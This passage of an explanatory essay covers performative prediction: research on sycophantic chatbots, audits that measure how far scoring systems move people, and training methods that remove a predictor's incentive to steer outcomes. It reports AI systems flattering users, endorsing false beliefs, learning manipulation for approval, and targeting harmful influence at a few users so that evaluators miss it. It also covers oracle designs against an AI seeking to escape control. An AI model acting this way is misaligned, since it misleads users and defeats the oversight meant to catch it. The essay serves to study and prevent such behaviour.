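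The share of rated conversations with such problems rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though the kind of people who submit ratings may have changed. They also found about 50 cases in which users had adopted false beliefs that Claude endorsed, and some appeared to have acted on them, for example by ending relationships. Most of these users still held the beliefs, so their approval is poor evidence that the conversations helped them. The researchers could examine only one conversation at a time, so they couldn't tell whether Claude gradually changed anyone.

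### How flattery affects people over time

Sycophancy was common in the models researchers tested in 2025. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a comparison of seven model families. When a user simply stated a wrong answer, the models agreed 64 percent of the time on average, with rates ranging from 47 to 95 percent.

A short exchange with a sycophantic model can make people more convinced that they are in the right in a personal dispute and less willing to repair the relationship. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports this effect in two experiments with 1,604 participants.

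In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people in the United States for three weeks. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that agreed with the user, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged the user, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day.

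At the end, people in the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group. They were also less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 in the neutral group), but they spent about as much time with other people. Over the three weeks they felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations.

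These effects are small, and three weeks is a short time. In a separate test with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues also found that one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 experiments on disputes, although the measures were different.

People also seem to like being flattered. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels, 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one tended to praise its objectivity.

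A company that selects its models for approval or repeat use therefore has an incentive to offer flattery, which makes people slightly more inclined to come back for advice. But Ibrahim and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to be sycophantic, so their results don't show that a system had learned to cultivate dependence. Testing for that would require training a system on users' behavior over weeks or months and seeing what it did. These experiments also didn't measure whether anyone became more predictable.

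### What greater capability changes

More capable systems can influence people in more ways. A credit model can only produce a number, and a recommender can only choose among items that already exist. A language model can write something new for each reader, and if it also works as a personal agent that sends emails and makes purchases for her, it can change her circumstances as well as her opinions. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system often has an incentive to change people when doing so is easy, but little incentive when it is difficult.

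Tailoring can make harmful influence harder to notice. Suppose a chatbot encourages dangerous behavior in 90 percent of its conversations with the 2 percent of users who reward it for doing so, and never with anyone else. If all users talk to it equally often, fewer than 2 percent of all conversations are harmful, and an evaluator who poses as an ordinary user will see none of them.

A system that plans further ahead can also benefit from slower kinds of influence. If showing an item loses a recommender one click today but makes the user click 0.05 times more on each later day, the recommender is half a click behind after 10 days and four clicks ahead after 100. Williams and colleagues tried training their model on conversations of up to ten steps instead of one or two and saw no significant increase in harmful behavior. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to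 make manipulation more effective. The result would also fit slow influence being hard to learn, but methods for training models on long tasks have improved a great deal since 2024.

A system with a better model of people would need less trial and error to learn what influences them. Russell notes that a recommender treats a person as just a history of clicks, and he expects systems that understand human psychology to be much more effective. Language models start with an advantage because they learn from human writing, which contains plenty of manipulation, as Carroll and colleagues note. A model can imitate that manipulation without being rewarded for it, and training on approval can then strengthen whichever forms win approval.

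For a system judged only on accuracy, though, a better model of people leaves less to gain from changing them. Suppose 80 percent of a group of borrowers will repay. A lender that can't tell them apart has a squared error of 0.16. A better model might identify four fifths of them as 95 percent likely to repay and the rest as 20 percent likely. If those estimates are right, the error falls to 0.07 without influencing the borrowers, and steering them could remove at most the remaining 0.07.

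Russell summarizes his worry as "the better the AI, the worse the outcome." That may be wrong about pure forecasters, but it is more plausible for systems rewarded for clicks or approval. A chatbot rewarded for approval gets nothing for perfectly predicting that a user will dislike an honest answer, but it can get more approval by giving her a different answer or by changing what she wants to hear.

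## Measuring how far a scoring system moves people

Suppose a lender predicts that 6 percent of one group of borrowers and 14 percent of another will default within a year, and exactly those shares do. The lender's records can't show how much of the difference its own prices caused. Accuracy after deployment therefore can't show whether a scoring system predicted what people would have done anyway or changed what they did.

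The evidence doesn't show how often similar borrowers default when nobody acts on their scores. If the two groups still default at 6 and 14 percent, the lender learned to predict a difference that already existed, but if both default at 10 percent, its actions created the difference.

### Running a holdout audit

A scorer can get this evidence from a holdout group, people chosen at random whose scores it computes but doesn't use. Krueger and colleagues tested learning algorithms before deployment, in small simulated worlds, whereas a holdout audit tests a finished model on real people. It has five steps:

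1. Freeze the model, so that its scores mean the same thing throughout the audit.
2. Choose a measure of welfare, such as money lost or injuries, before seeing any results.
3. Compute a score for everyone.
4. Pick the holdout group at random and hide its scores from anyone who could act on them. These people get a specified alternative, such as the lender's standard interest rate.
5. When the outcomes are in, compare the two groups' error, spread of outcomes and welfare, separately for people with similar scores.

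If people respond to the score directly, the scorer must also tell the holdout group that its scores won't count. A driver who thinks her insurer is scoring her may drive carefully even if the insurer ignores the result, so the audit would miss that effect.

The holdout group's error is the model's error on people it hasn't influenced, and learning reduces this error. The scored group's error minus the holdout group's error is the part due to influence. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p).

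The lender that gained accuracy by exaggerating its predictions, in the example based on Tsoy and colleagues' formulas, would get these results:

| Group | Predicted to repay | Repay: holdout / scored | Error: holdout / scored | Spread: holdout / scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly repays | 90% | 80% / 82% | 0.170 / 0.154 | 0.160 / 0.148 |
| Mostly defaults | 10% | 20% / 18% | 0.170 / 0.154 | 0.160 / 0.148 |

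If the groups are equally large, half of all borrowers repay with or without the scores, so an audit of only the overall default rate would show no effect. The last step therefore compares people with similar scores.

The next table suggests how to read the main combinations of results.

| Error in scored group | Spread | Welfare | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same | The scores have little effect, and any accuracy comes from learning |
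| Lower | Lower | Better | People became more predictable and benefited, as when drivers have fewer crashes |
| Lower | Lower | Worse | People became more predictable at their own expense, as when high prices push a group that mostly defaults further into default |
| Lower | Same | Worse | A wrong prediction came true, as when a forecast of 60 percent raises default from 40 to 60 percent |
| Higher | Higher | Better | A warning worked, as when students predicted to fail get help and some of them pass |
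| Higher | Higher | Worse | A good score backfired, as when safe drivers grow careless |

These results show a model's effects but not why the scorer chose it. To investigate why, an auditor could compare the models a company keeps with those it rejects. If the company repeatedly keeps models with a larger error in the holdout group and a smaller one in the scored group, it is selecting for steering.

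### How many people an audit needs

Suppose a lender expects its scores to reduce defaults from 10 to 9 percent. It wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if there is none. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two default rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent risk, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80 percent chance. The formula gives about 13,500 people per group. Because it divides by the square of the difference, detecting a fall to 9.5 percent would take about 55,000 people per group, and detecting a fall to 5 percent would take about 430.

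Realistic effects may be small enough that detecting them takes a large sample. Judging by the credit card experiment in Mexico, lowering a borrower's predicted risk of default by five percentage points would lower the actual risk by only about 0.65 points. Detecting that would take roughly 32,000 people per group, and a lender that wants separate answers for several ranges of scores would need groups of about that size in each range. A county court has too few defendants for such a test, though a national bank has enough customers.

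The holdout group can be smaller if the scored group is larger. With 19 scored borrowers for each one in the holdout group, the lender could detect the fall from 10 to 9 percent by withholding about 7,400 scores instead of 13,500.

### Performative power

An audit compares a model with one alternative. Performative power, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, takes in every model a scorer could deploy:

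P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

The sum runs over every person u in a population U. F is the set of models the scorer could deploy, z(u) is a person's data now, and z_f(u) is what her data would be under model f. The function dist measures the size of the change, in whatever unit the auditor cares about. The "sup" selects the model that would cause the largest average change.

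Nobody can try every model, but a single trial gives a lower bound on performative power, because the largest possible effect is at least as large as the one observed. Changes in opposite directions don't cancel out, because each is measured as a distance, which can't be negative. In the lending example, dropping the scores would change repayment by 2 points in each group, in opposite directions, so the lender's performative power is at least 2 points even though its overall repayment rate would stay the same.

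Performative power, P, limits the gain from steering to 4LP, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. This bound is useful only when P is tiny. In the lending example, L is 1, and the lender could lower repayment by 16 points in the group that mostly repays by predicting that nobody will repay. The bound is then 4 × 1 × 0.16 = 0.64, which is four times the lender's total error, while the actual gain from steering is 0.006.

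Hardt and colleagues also studied where this power comes from, using the model in which people pay to change their features. People will spend no more to qualify for a service than the extra value it gives them over their next best option. If a loan is worth $100 to someone and another lender's loan is worth $70, she will spend at most $30 to qualify for the first. So even a monopolist has no power over people who would do just as well without its service.

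A firm's power is greatest when it can set a different rule for each person. A single cutoff leaves many people unaffected, because some already qualify and others are too far from it to try. With a separate cutoff for each person, the firm could push everyone to change as much as they are willing to.

Competition can remove a firm's power to influence people. When two firms offer identical services, each ends up setting the lowest cutoff at which it doesn't lose money. A firm that raised its cutoff would lose its customers to its rival and have nobody left to influence. This result assumes that people switch firms for the slightest advantage, but borrowers and drivers often don't.

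It also concerns one firm at a time. They also model a market in which many small firms share the same customers and the same goal. Each firm has little power, and together they settle close to a stable predictive model for the whole market. If they colluded, they would choose the optimal one. A stable model can still change what people do. One lender among hundreds may have almost no power over how people manage their money, even if the credit score that all the lenders use has a great deal.

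### An experiment on search results

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured the performative power of search engines without the companies' help. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that could rearrange a page of search results before it appeared. For each search, the extension randomly showed the original page, a page with two of the top three results swapped, or a page without shopping boxes or ads. It recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the sites people visited. Over five months it collected 45,625 usable clicks, nearly all on Google.

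Moving the top result down one place reduced its share of clicks from 43 to 24 percent. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. On the few pages that had shopping boxes, the boxes, ads and a one-place demotion together reduced the top result's clicks by 66 percent.

Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks. A search engine that judged its rankings by clicks could therefore find evidence for several different rankings, just as a lender's records support a stable model. But Google's order wasn't arbitrary, because its top choice got more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension put them first.

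The background to the experiment is an antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favoring its own shopping service in search results. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show how their figures could help in such a case. Suppose a rival shopping site gets 80 percent of its referrals from Google, and 70 percent of those come when it is in the top two results. If Google could take away about 53 percent of the clicks in those positions, a deliberately cautious figure, it would control 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30 percent, of the site's referrals.

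The participants were people the researchers knew or contacted, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone, but the Commission had reported an effect of similar size in Britain for a two-place demotion. The experiment also assumed that rearranging one search wouldn't affect how people behaved in later ones. It therefore measures how far a search engine can redirect people during a single search, but not whether it changes what they look for later.

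### Auditing without an experiment

If a scorer won't withhold any scores, an auditor may still be able to estimate their effect from ordinary records. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, suggest training a second model that takes the recorded prediction as an input, along with the person's features. The aim is to estimate

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

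This is the average outcome Y for people with features x if the scorer gave them the prediction ŷ. The "do" means the scorer sets the prediction, as in an experiment.

The method fails if the features completely determine the prediction. Suppose a borrower's chance of default, in percentage points, is 4 for each missed payment plus half of whatever the lender predicts, and the lender predicts 8 points per missed payment. Someone with three missed payments gets a prediction of 24 percent, and her actual risk is also 24 percent, with 12 points from the missed payments and 12 from the effect of the prediction. The records fit this true explanation perfectly, but they fit just as well if the missed payments account for all of the risk, or if the prediction does. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that more data of the same kind can't distinguish these explanations, and they describe three conditions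 under which they can be told apart.

The simplest is randomness in the predictions, such as noise added to protect privacy. Similar people then get different predictions, and the auditor can compare their outcomes, though only across the range of predictions they received. Lenders in the South African and Mexican experiments assigned interest rates at random to learn about their effects. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say that regulation prevents lenders from doing this, which can't be true everywhere.

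When predictions come in categories, the auditor can also measure the effect by comparing people on either side of a cutoff, as Stevenson and Doleac did in Virginia. The result applies only to people near the cutoff, unless the auditor assumes that the effects of the features and the label are additive.

The other condition is that the prediction function is more complicated than the natural relationship between features and outcome. Suppose the lender's predictions for the same borrowers had been 8 points per missed payment plus the square of the number of missed payments. Their risk would then be 8 points per missed payment plus half the square. If the auditor knows that missed payments by themselves raise risk in a straight line, the squared term in the outcomes can only come from the predictions. It is half as large as the squared term in the predictions, so half of each prediction is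 passed on to the outcome. But if the natural relationship is curved too, the auditor will get the wrong answer and won't be able to detect the error from the data.

In simulations with census data, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that adding the prediction as an input solved the problem under each of these conditions. When none of them held, forecasts for a new model were worse with the prediction included than without it. The method assumes that scores don't lead people to change their features, so it suits a hospital's risk score better than a driver score. To use it, organizations must also record what they predicted for each person, and the data sets that researchers use seldom include those predictions.

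### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Schools want their dropout warnings to be self-negating, meaning that a student labeled high-risk gets help and then graduates. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, tested whether this happened in a statewide system. Every year, the system estimated each public middle-school student's chance of graduating on time and labeled the student low, moderate or high risk. Counselors used the labels mainly to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first.

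The scores ranked students well. Among about 215,000 eighth-graders, 97 percent of the low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of the moderate-risk and fewer than 70 percent of the high-risk students. The AUC was 0.80, lower than the 0.86 expected from earlier work on the system. The difference could mean that help had kept some high-risk students in school, or that the earlier estimate was too optimistic.

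Wisconsin had no holdout group, so Perdomo and colleagues compared students on either side of the cutoff between moderate and high risk. They estimated that the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points. But only 1,888 students were close enough to the cutoff to compare, and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 11.6, so the label may have had no effect or helped a great deal. Perdomo's 2023 doctoral thesis, which includes an earlier version of the study, concluded that the scores "are not performative," but the interval is too wide to support that conclusion.

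The researchers would have needed about four times as many students near the cutoff to detect an effect of 4.8 points reliably with this method. A randomized trial would have needed only about 850 students in each group, fewer in total than the study had, assuming that 83 percent of these students would graduate without the label.

Even with a clear result, schools might not have known what to do. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state ran the system from 2012 to 2023 without telling schools how to act on the scores or systematically recording what help students got.

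Perdomo and colleagues also argue that the state could have chosen students just as effectively from facts about their schools and districts, without individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10 percent of the state's dropouts. An audit could test this by using only school and district facts to choose which students in the holdout group get help.

### The costs and limits of audits

Giving the holdout group some other form of help would also weaken the main ethical objection to audits, which is that withholding a score can deprive someone of help she needs. The objection is strongest when there is already good evidence that the scores help people. There was no such evidence in Wisconsin, and a school that labels every student without knowing whether the labels work is also experimenting, but learns little from it. When a score mostly leads to punishment or higher prices, the holdout group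 may be better off. The scorer can limit the harm by keeping the holdout group small and ending the audit early if one group is clearly doing worse.

Another difficulty is that scoring some people can affect others. Suppose a school has 20 tutoring places, and tutoring produces one extra graduate for every two students tutored. Without scores, counselors would split the places evenly between 100 students in the scored group and 100 in the holdout group. With scores, they give 16 to the scored group and 4 to the holdout group. In the audit, the scored group has six more graduates than the holdout group, but the school has no more in total than it would without scores.

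Randomizing whole schools, courts or bank branches avoids much of this problem but requires a larger sample because people in the same place tend to have similar outcomes. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each place and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 100 borrowers per branch and a correlation of 0.02, the lender that needed 13,500 people per group would need about 40,000.

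Slow effects are even harder to measure. Perdomo and colleagues describe a federal trial that began in 2014, in which about half of 73 schools, chosen at random, adopted an early warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence, but the system had no effect on suspensions or low grades. The trial was too short to measure graduation, which comes more than four years after an eighth-grader gets her score. A longer audit would detect more of these effects, but it would also withhold scores for longer, and the frozen model would go out of date.

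A scorer that changes many people also makes it harder to learn about everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues proved limits on how much worse a model can do on new people than on the sample it was trained on. The limits loosen as a larger share of the sample changes in response to predictions. The worst case is when the sample does what the model predicts and the wider population does the opposite. For example, a navigation app's test users might follow its forecasts while other drivers do the reverse.

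One example uses records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Within two weeks, 1,816 of them, or 3 percent, had changed in at least one recorded feature. In the example, these changes count as responses to predictions used to assign job training. With 95 percent confidence, a model retrained on these people would do at most 0.30 worse in log loss on the whole population. That is a lot, since always predicting 50 percent gives a log loss of 0.69. The changes account for 0.29 of this limit, and the limited sample size for 0.01. The actual difference would probably be much smaller, because the limit covers the worst case.

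Rodemann and colleagues get their strongest guarantee for a model fitted to data collected before anyone reacted to a prediction. They recommend using that model and drawing on later data only to estimate how many people respond. A scorer with a permanent holdout group would keep collecting data nearly unaffected by its predictions, even after its model had changed everyone else's behavior.

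## Training predictors that gain nothing from influence

A holdout group shows how much a scorer changes people's behavior, but the scorer may still become more accurate by changing it. Since 2017, researchers have proposed several ways to train a predictor so that it gains nothing from its influence. The lending example based on Tsoy and colleagues' formulas is a convenient way to test these methods. Without influence, 80 percent of a group would repay, and every five points added to the forecast raise repayment by one point. The accurate forecast is 80 percent, but a lender that minimizes its error on the loans it makes would forecast 90.

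### Fitting the model to old records

The simplest proposal is to fit the model to existing records and not reward it for anything that happens afterward. The model's predictions can't change those records. If they show that 80 percent of a group of borrowers repaid, training favors a forecast of 80 percent over one of 90 percent. This is stricter than ordinary myopic training, in which the immediate result may already include borrowers' reactions to the forecast.

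This may make the lender's forecasts less accurate. If borrowers react against their forecasts, as in the earlier example with a negative response, the lender will go on predicting 80 percent while 68 percent repay. It can refit the model to newer records, but those contain the effects of its own forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Under the response they assume, a forecast of 10, 60 or 90 percent would prove accurate. A newspaper that keeps refitting its forecast to the resulting chance of a run will end up at 10 percent if it starts at 50, and at 90 percent if it starts at 70. The difference would matter a great deal to the bank's customers, but Oesterheld and colleagues think refitting could be safer than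 letting a system pick the forecast that maximizes its score, because the result depends on the starting point rather than on a goal.

A model trained only on old records might also start to steer outcomes once deployed. Hudson describes several ways this could happen. For instance, the model might compare possible forecasts and choose the one with the highest expected score, which for the lender would be 90 percent. Training on old records can't rule this out, because forecasts can't change outcomes that are already recorded, so the best-scoring forecast there is also the accurate one.

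### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody sees

In AI safety research, an oracle is a system that does nothing but answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a "counterfactual oracle," which can earn a reward only when nobody sees its answer. With some small probability, the operators hide the answer, and an automated system waits for the outcome and scores it. The reward is

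R = I × S(F, o)

where o is the answer, F is what actually happens, S measures accuracy, and I is 1 if the operators hid the answer and 0 if they didn't.

Suppose a lender makes 100,000 loans a year to the group in the example and hides 1 percent of its forecasts. The model makes each forecast first, and a random draw then decides whether to hide it. The roughly 1,000 borrowers whose forecasts are hidden get the standard interest rate, and only their repayments are used to train the model. The other 99,000 or so borrowers get rates based on their forecasts.

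| Forecast | Hidden loans: repay | Hidden loans: error (counts) | Other loans: repay | Other loans: error (ignored) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.160 | 80% | 0.160 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.170 | 82% | 0.154 |

Forecasting 90 percent would still improve accuracy on the loans the lender prices, but it would worsen accuracy on the hidden cases, which are the only ones that count toward the model's score. The hidden cases have to be drawn after the forecast, or the model could learn to answer differently in those cases than in the rest.

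The lender now learns from 1,000 loans instead of 100,000, so it can estimate the group's repayment rate only to within about 2.5 percentage points, rather than a quarter of a point. It also no longer prices the hidden loans according to risk.

A less obvious drawback is that the forecasts predict what would happen if nobody read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When they published a prediction, the company's profit became the sum of 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been and 60 percent of the prediction. If a company would have made 6 and the network published a prediction of 6, the company made 7.8. Only a prediction of 10.5 would have been correct. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

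Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, considers this a basic flaw, since people who have read an answer are not in the world it describes. For warnings, though, people often want to know about that world. A hospital deciding whom to help needs to know who would be readmitted without help. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes a related point, that predictions of risks ought to become self-negating. It also describes a variant in which the hiding happens only in the system's planning model. A lender could then use all its scores, but the forecasts would depend on how well that model represents a world without the scores.

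Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed a superintelligent system with the goal of escaping human control, and their design still depends on several precautions. The system must have no way to manipulate the automated scoring. The operators must be able to define the outcome precisely and observe it in the hidden cases. For example, asking whether a treatment works is useful only if somebody tries the treatment even when the answer is hidden. The operators also must not respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first could then predict the effects of the second one's answer. Credit scoring often breaks this last rule, because a borrower whose score one lender hides may already have been affected by a similar score at another.

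They also proposed a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers. That could stop a system from persuading people to release it from confinement, but it wouldn't stop ordinary steering. The lender in the example can steer with a credit score, which is a single number.

### Changing the scoring rule

Nobody would need to hide forecasts if some way of scoring visible ones rewarded honesty. Proper scoring rules, such as squared error, reward it as long as the forecaster can't affect the outcome:

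S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q)

Here S(p, q) is the expected score for a forecast of p when the true probability is q. For a yes-or-no outcome, every proper rule comes from a curve G that bends upward, with slope g:

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p)

The right-hand side is the height, at q, of the tangent to the curve at p. The tangent never rises above the curve, so the forecaster does best by forecasting honestly, which earns G(q). But a curve that bends upward is highest at one of its ends, so a forecaster who can change q has a reason to push it toward an end, whichever proper rule the lender picks.

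If f(p) is the probability that results from announcing p, setting the slope of the expected score to zero gives the size of the distortion:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p)

The term f′(p) is the strength of people's response to the forecast. For squared error, g(p)/g′(p) equals p − 1/2, so the gap between forecast and outcome is the response strength times the forecast's distance from 50 percent. In the lending example, the forecast is 90 percent and 82 percent repay, a gap of 0.2 × 40 = 8 points. Oesterheld and colleagues proved general bounds on this gap. They also showed that dividing such a bound by one minus the response strength bounds how far the forecast can be from the self-consistent one. In the example, this gives 8/0.8 = 10 points, exactly the distance between the forecast of 90 percent and the self-consistent forecast of 80 percent.

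When people respond more strongly to forecasts, the results can be worse. In the bank-run example, the honest forecasts of 10 and 90 percent both have a squared error of 0.09. Announcing that a run is certain gives the lowest error, 0.054, because the announcement raises the chance of a run to 94.6 percent.

Oesterheld and colleagues found that when there are only two outcomes, a different proper rule can make the gap arbitrarily small, but it penalizes errors very unevenly. In the lending example, an exponential rule that keeps the gap to one point penalizes a small error near 80 percent about 22,000 times as heavily as the same error near 30 percent. Training with this rule might do little to make a model accurate on the 30 percent cases. They proved that every rule that keeps the gap very small has this kind of problem, and that with three or more outcomes no proper rule can make the gap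 arbitrarily small. In their simulations with five outcomes and randomly chosen responses, the best-scoring forecast was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the actual probabilities.

### Forecasters that compete

Hudson showed in 2024 that scoring two forecasters against each other can remove an incentive to misreport that remains when each is scored alone. In the earlier example, half of borrowers would repay under plan A and a quarter under plan B, but a forecaster could improve her score by claiming only 20 percent for plan A. If the lender instead hires two forecasters, pays each the difference between her log score and the other's, and believes the more favorable forecast for each plan, both report plan B's rate honestly.

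| First forecaster on plan A | Second forecaster on plan A | Plan chosen | First forecaster's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | B | 0 |
| 20% | 50% (honest) | A | −0.22 |
| 50% (honest) | 20% | A | +0.22 |
| 50% (honest) | 50% (honest) | A | 0 |

If both forecasters lie, either can gain by switching to the truth. With squared error, for example, the uncertainty they both face cancels when the lender subtracts one error from the other. Only the gap between each forecast and the expected outcome affects the score, so neither forecaster gains by steering the lender toward a more predictable plan.

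Hudson also proved that this kind of zero-sum payment is the only rule that works without depending on which outcomes the lender prefers, so developers shouldn't expect such honesty to emerge by accident.

The experiments used a small artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained in the ordinary way, with credit for their effect on the decision, became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all actions. The decision-maker's results also stopped improving early. Networks trained on the zero-sum score kept improving on all three measures. Zero-sum training with two different forecasts from the same network also removed manipulation that the network had learned, and it worked faster than removing the reward for manipulation.

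The proofs assume that both forecasters have the same information. If one knows much more about plan B, she expects to beat the other by more under that plan, so she has a reason to promote it. Using two copies of one model reduces this problem, and in Hudson's experiments small differences between the forecasts did not lead to dishonesty.

### Removing credit for one route of influence

Causal influence diagrams make it possible to see an incentive before training begins. They show a system's decision, the things it affects and the objective it is trained on, with an arrow wherever one directly affects another. In Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, the questions are which parts of the diagram a system has a reason to observe and which it has a reason to control. A credit scorer's forecast can affect its error by two routes:

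```
forecast → error
forecast → interest rate → repayment → error
```

In the diagram, the upper route is learning and the lower one is steering. A system can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its objective. *Agent Incentives* (2021) calls this incentive an "instrumental control incentive" and leaves rules for individual routes to later work.

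Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed a way to train a system without rewarding it for influence through a particular route. The designers first decide which part of the world is "delicate," meaning that it is hard to specify what the system should aim for there and easy to do harm by manipulating it. They then compute the reward as if that part had developed as it would have under some default action. For the credit scorer, that means measuring error against the 80 percent who would repay at the standard interest rate, which makes 80 percent the best forecast again.

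The method can also separate acceptable from unacceptable ways of making money. Suppose a program sets credit limits, and raising one customer's limit costs the bank $50 a year. The higher limit brings in $40 from purchases she would have made anyway and $60 because she gets used to spending more. An ordinary program would raise the limit for a profit of $50. If the bank marks her spending habits as delicate, the program counts only the $40, which is less than the cost, so it doesn't raise the limit.

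The bank can't measure the $40 by experiment, because it would have to observe the customer with the higher limit but with the habits she would have had without it. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally can't identify such effects once they unfold over several steps, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. The researchers suggest simulating what would happen under a policy the designers trust, assuming that the delicate part changes as it usually does, or holding it at its starting value.

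They tested all three in the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues built, treating users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the site. Interests drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. They still drifted because the simulation made users more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat. Context swapping looked effective early on but eventually led to more drift.

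Removing an incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate part is also "stable," meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues think political opinions might be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many directions, but they say stability is hard to prove. A borrower's finances are probably less stable, because a lender that is indifferent to whether its customers default can still bankrupt them with high prices.

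### Penalizing shifts away from a baseline

Another approach penalizes the changes themselves, whatever caused them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed estimating how a recommender would change its users before it is deployed. The researchers train a model on past records of what users saw and chose. The model infers a user's current preferences, predicts their next choice, adds that choice to their history and repeats. This simulates months of use under an untried recommender.

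The penalty requires a baseline of "safe shifts," changes in preferences that the designers are willing to trust. It adds up how much more users value the items they choose under their new preferences than they would have under the baseline ones. Suppose one recommender leads users to items they now rate at 9 but would have rated at 4 under the baseline, and another leads them to items they now rate at 7 but would have rated at 6. If the penalty equals the gap between the two ratings, the first recommender scores 9 − 5 = 4 and the second scores 7 − 1 = 6, so the second scores higher even though users now rate its items lower.

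Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose preferences followed a model from earlier research. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximize long-term engagement drove nearly everyone's preferences to the same place, and a myopic one pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly. On the researchers' measure, the long-term recommender did 35 percent worse than the myopic one, which did 40 percent worse than one trained with the penalty. The learned model predicted the shifts almost as well as the true equations did. Real users might be harder to predict, since the method assumes researchers know how preferences turn into choices.

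The penalty depends on the baseline used to measure shifts in what people want. If the baseline is what users wanted at the start, the system is penalized whenever they grow out of something. Carroll and colleagues prefer a baseline of "natural" shifts, which they approximate by simulating a recommender that picks items at random. But a random feed also influences people, and lending has no obvious equivalent. A customer who learns to pay on time after a lender's reminders departs from the baseline, as does one who slides into debt, so the penalty would fall on some real improvement. The researchers accept that their list of safe shifts will be incomplete and that the penalty will sometimes fall on harmless systems.

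### Forecasting every available action

A lender could also ask the predictor to estimate what would happen under each set of loan terms, rather than give a single forecast. Someone else would then choose the terms that do the most for borrowers, within what the lender can afford. A forecast that already specifies the lender's response can't change the outcome through that response. This is close to what Khosrowi and van Basshuysen want from risk tools in court.

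The lender needs good data on every option, which is expensive to get. It also needs honest forecasts for the options it rejects, whose results it never sees. One solution, which Hudson attributes to Chen and colleagues, is to occasionally choose at random from all the options, including terrible ones. With competing forecasters, the lender can limit the random choice to options it finds acceptable. A long list is manageable because the lender can repeatedly compare one half with the other, and ten comparisons are enough for about 1,000 options.

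Each option has to be specific. If "plan A" leaves open how often the lender's staff will phone late payers, a pessimistic forecast could change how often they call, and the forecast would again influence the outcome.

The choice of welfare measure matters more as the predictor improves. Suppose the lender picks the terms that customers will rate most highly a year later. Help with budgeting would save a customer $300 and earn a rating of 6.5 out of 10, while a higher credit limit would cost her $200 in interest and earn a 7.5. The lender would raise the limit, even if the forecasts were perfectly honest. If the system also learns from the ratings, its training rewards making customers easier to please. Dollars saved or preferences recorded before the loan would be harder to influence, but these measures leave out some of what customers care about.

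### Predictors without goals

The most ambitious proposal is the "Scientist AI", a very capable AI that makes predictions but has no goals. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues described it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They conceded that when several forecasts would each come true if announced, even a purely predictive system could effectively choose among them.

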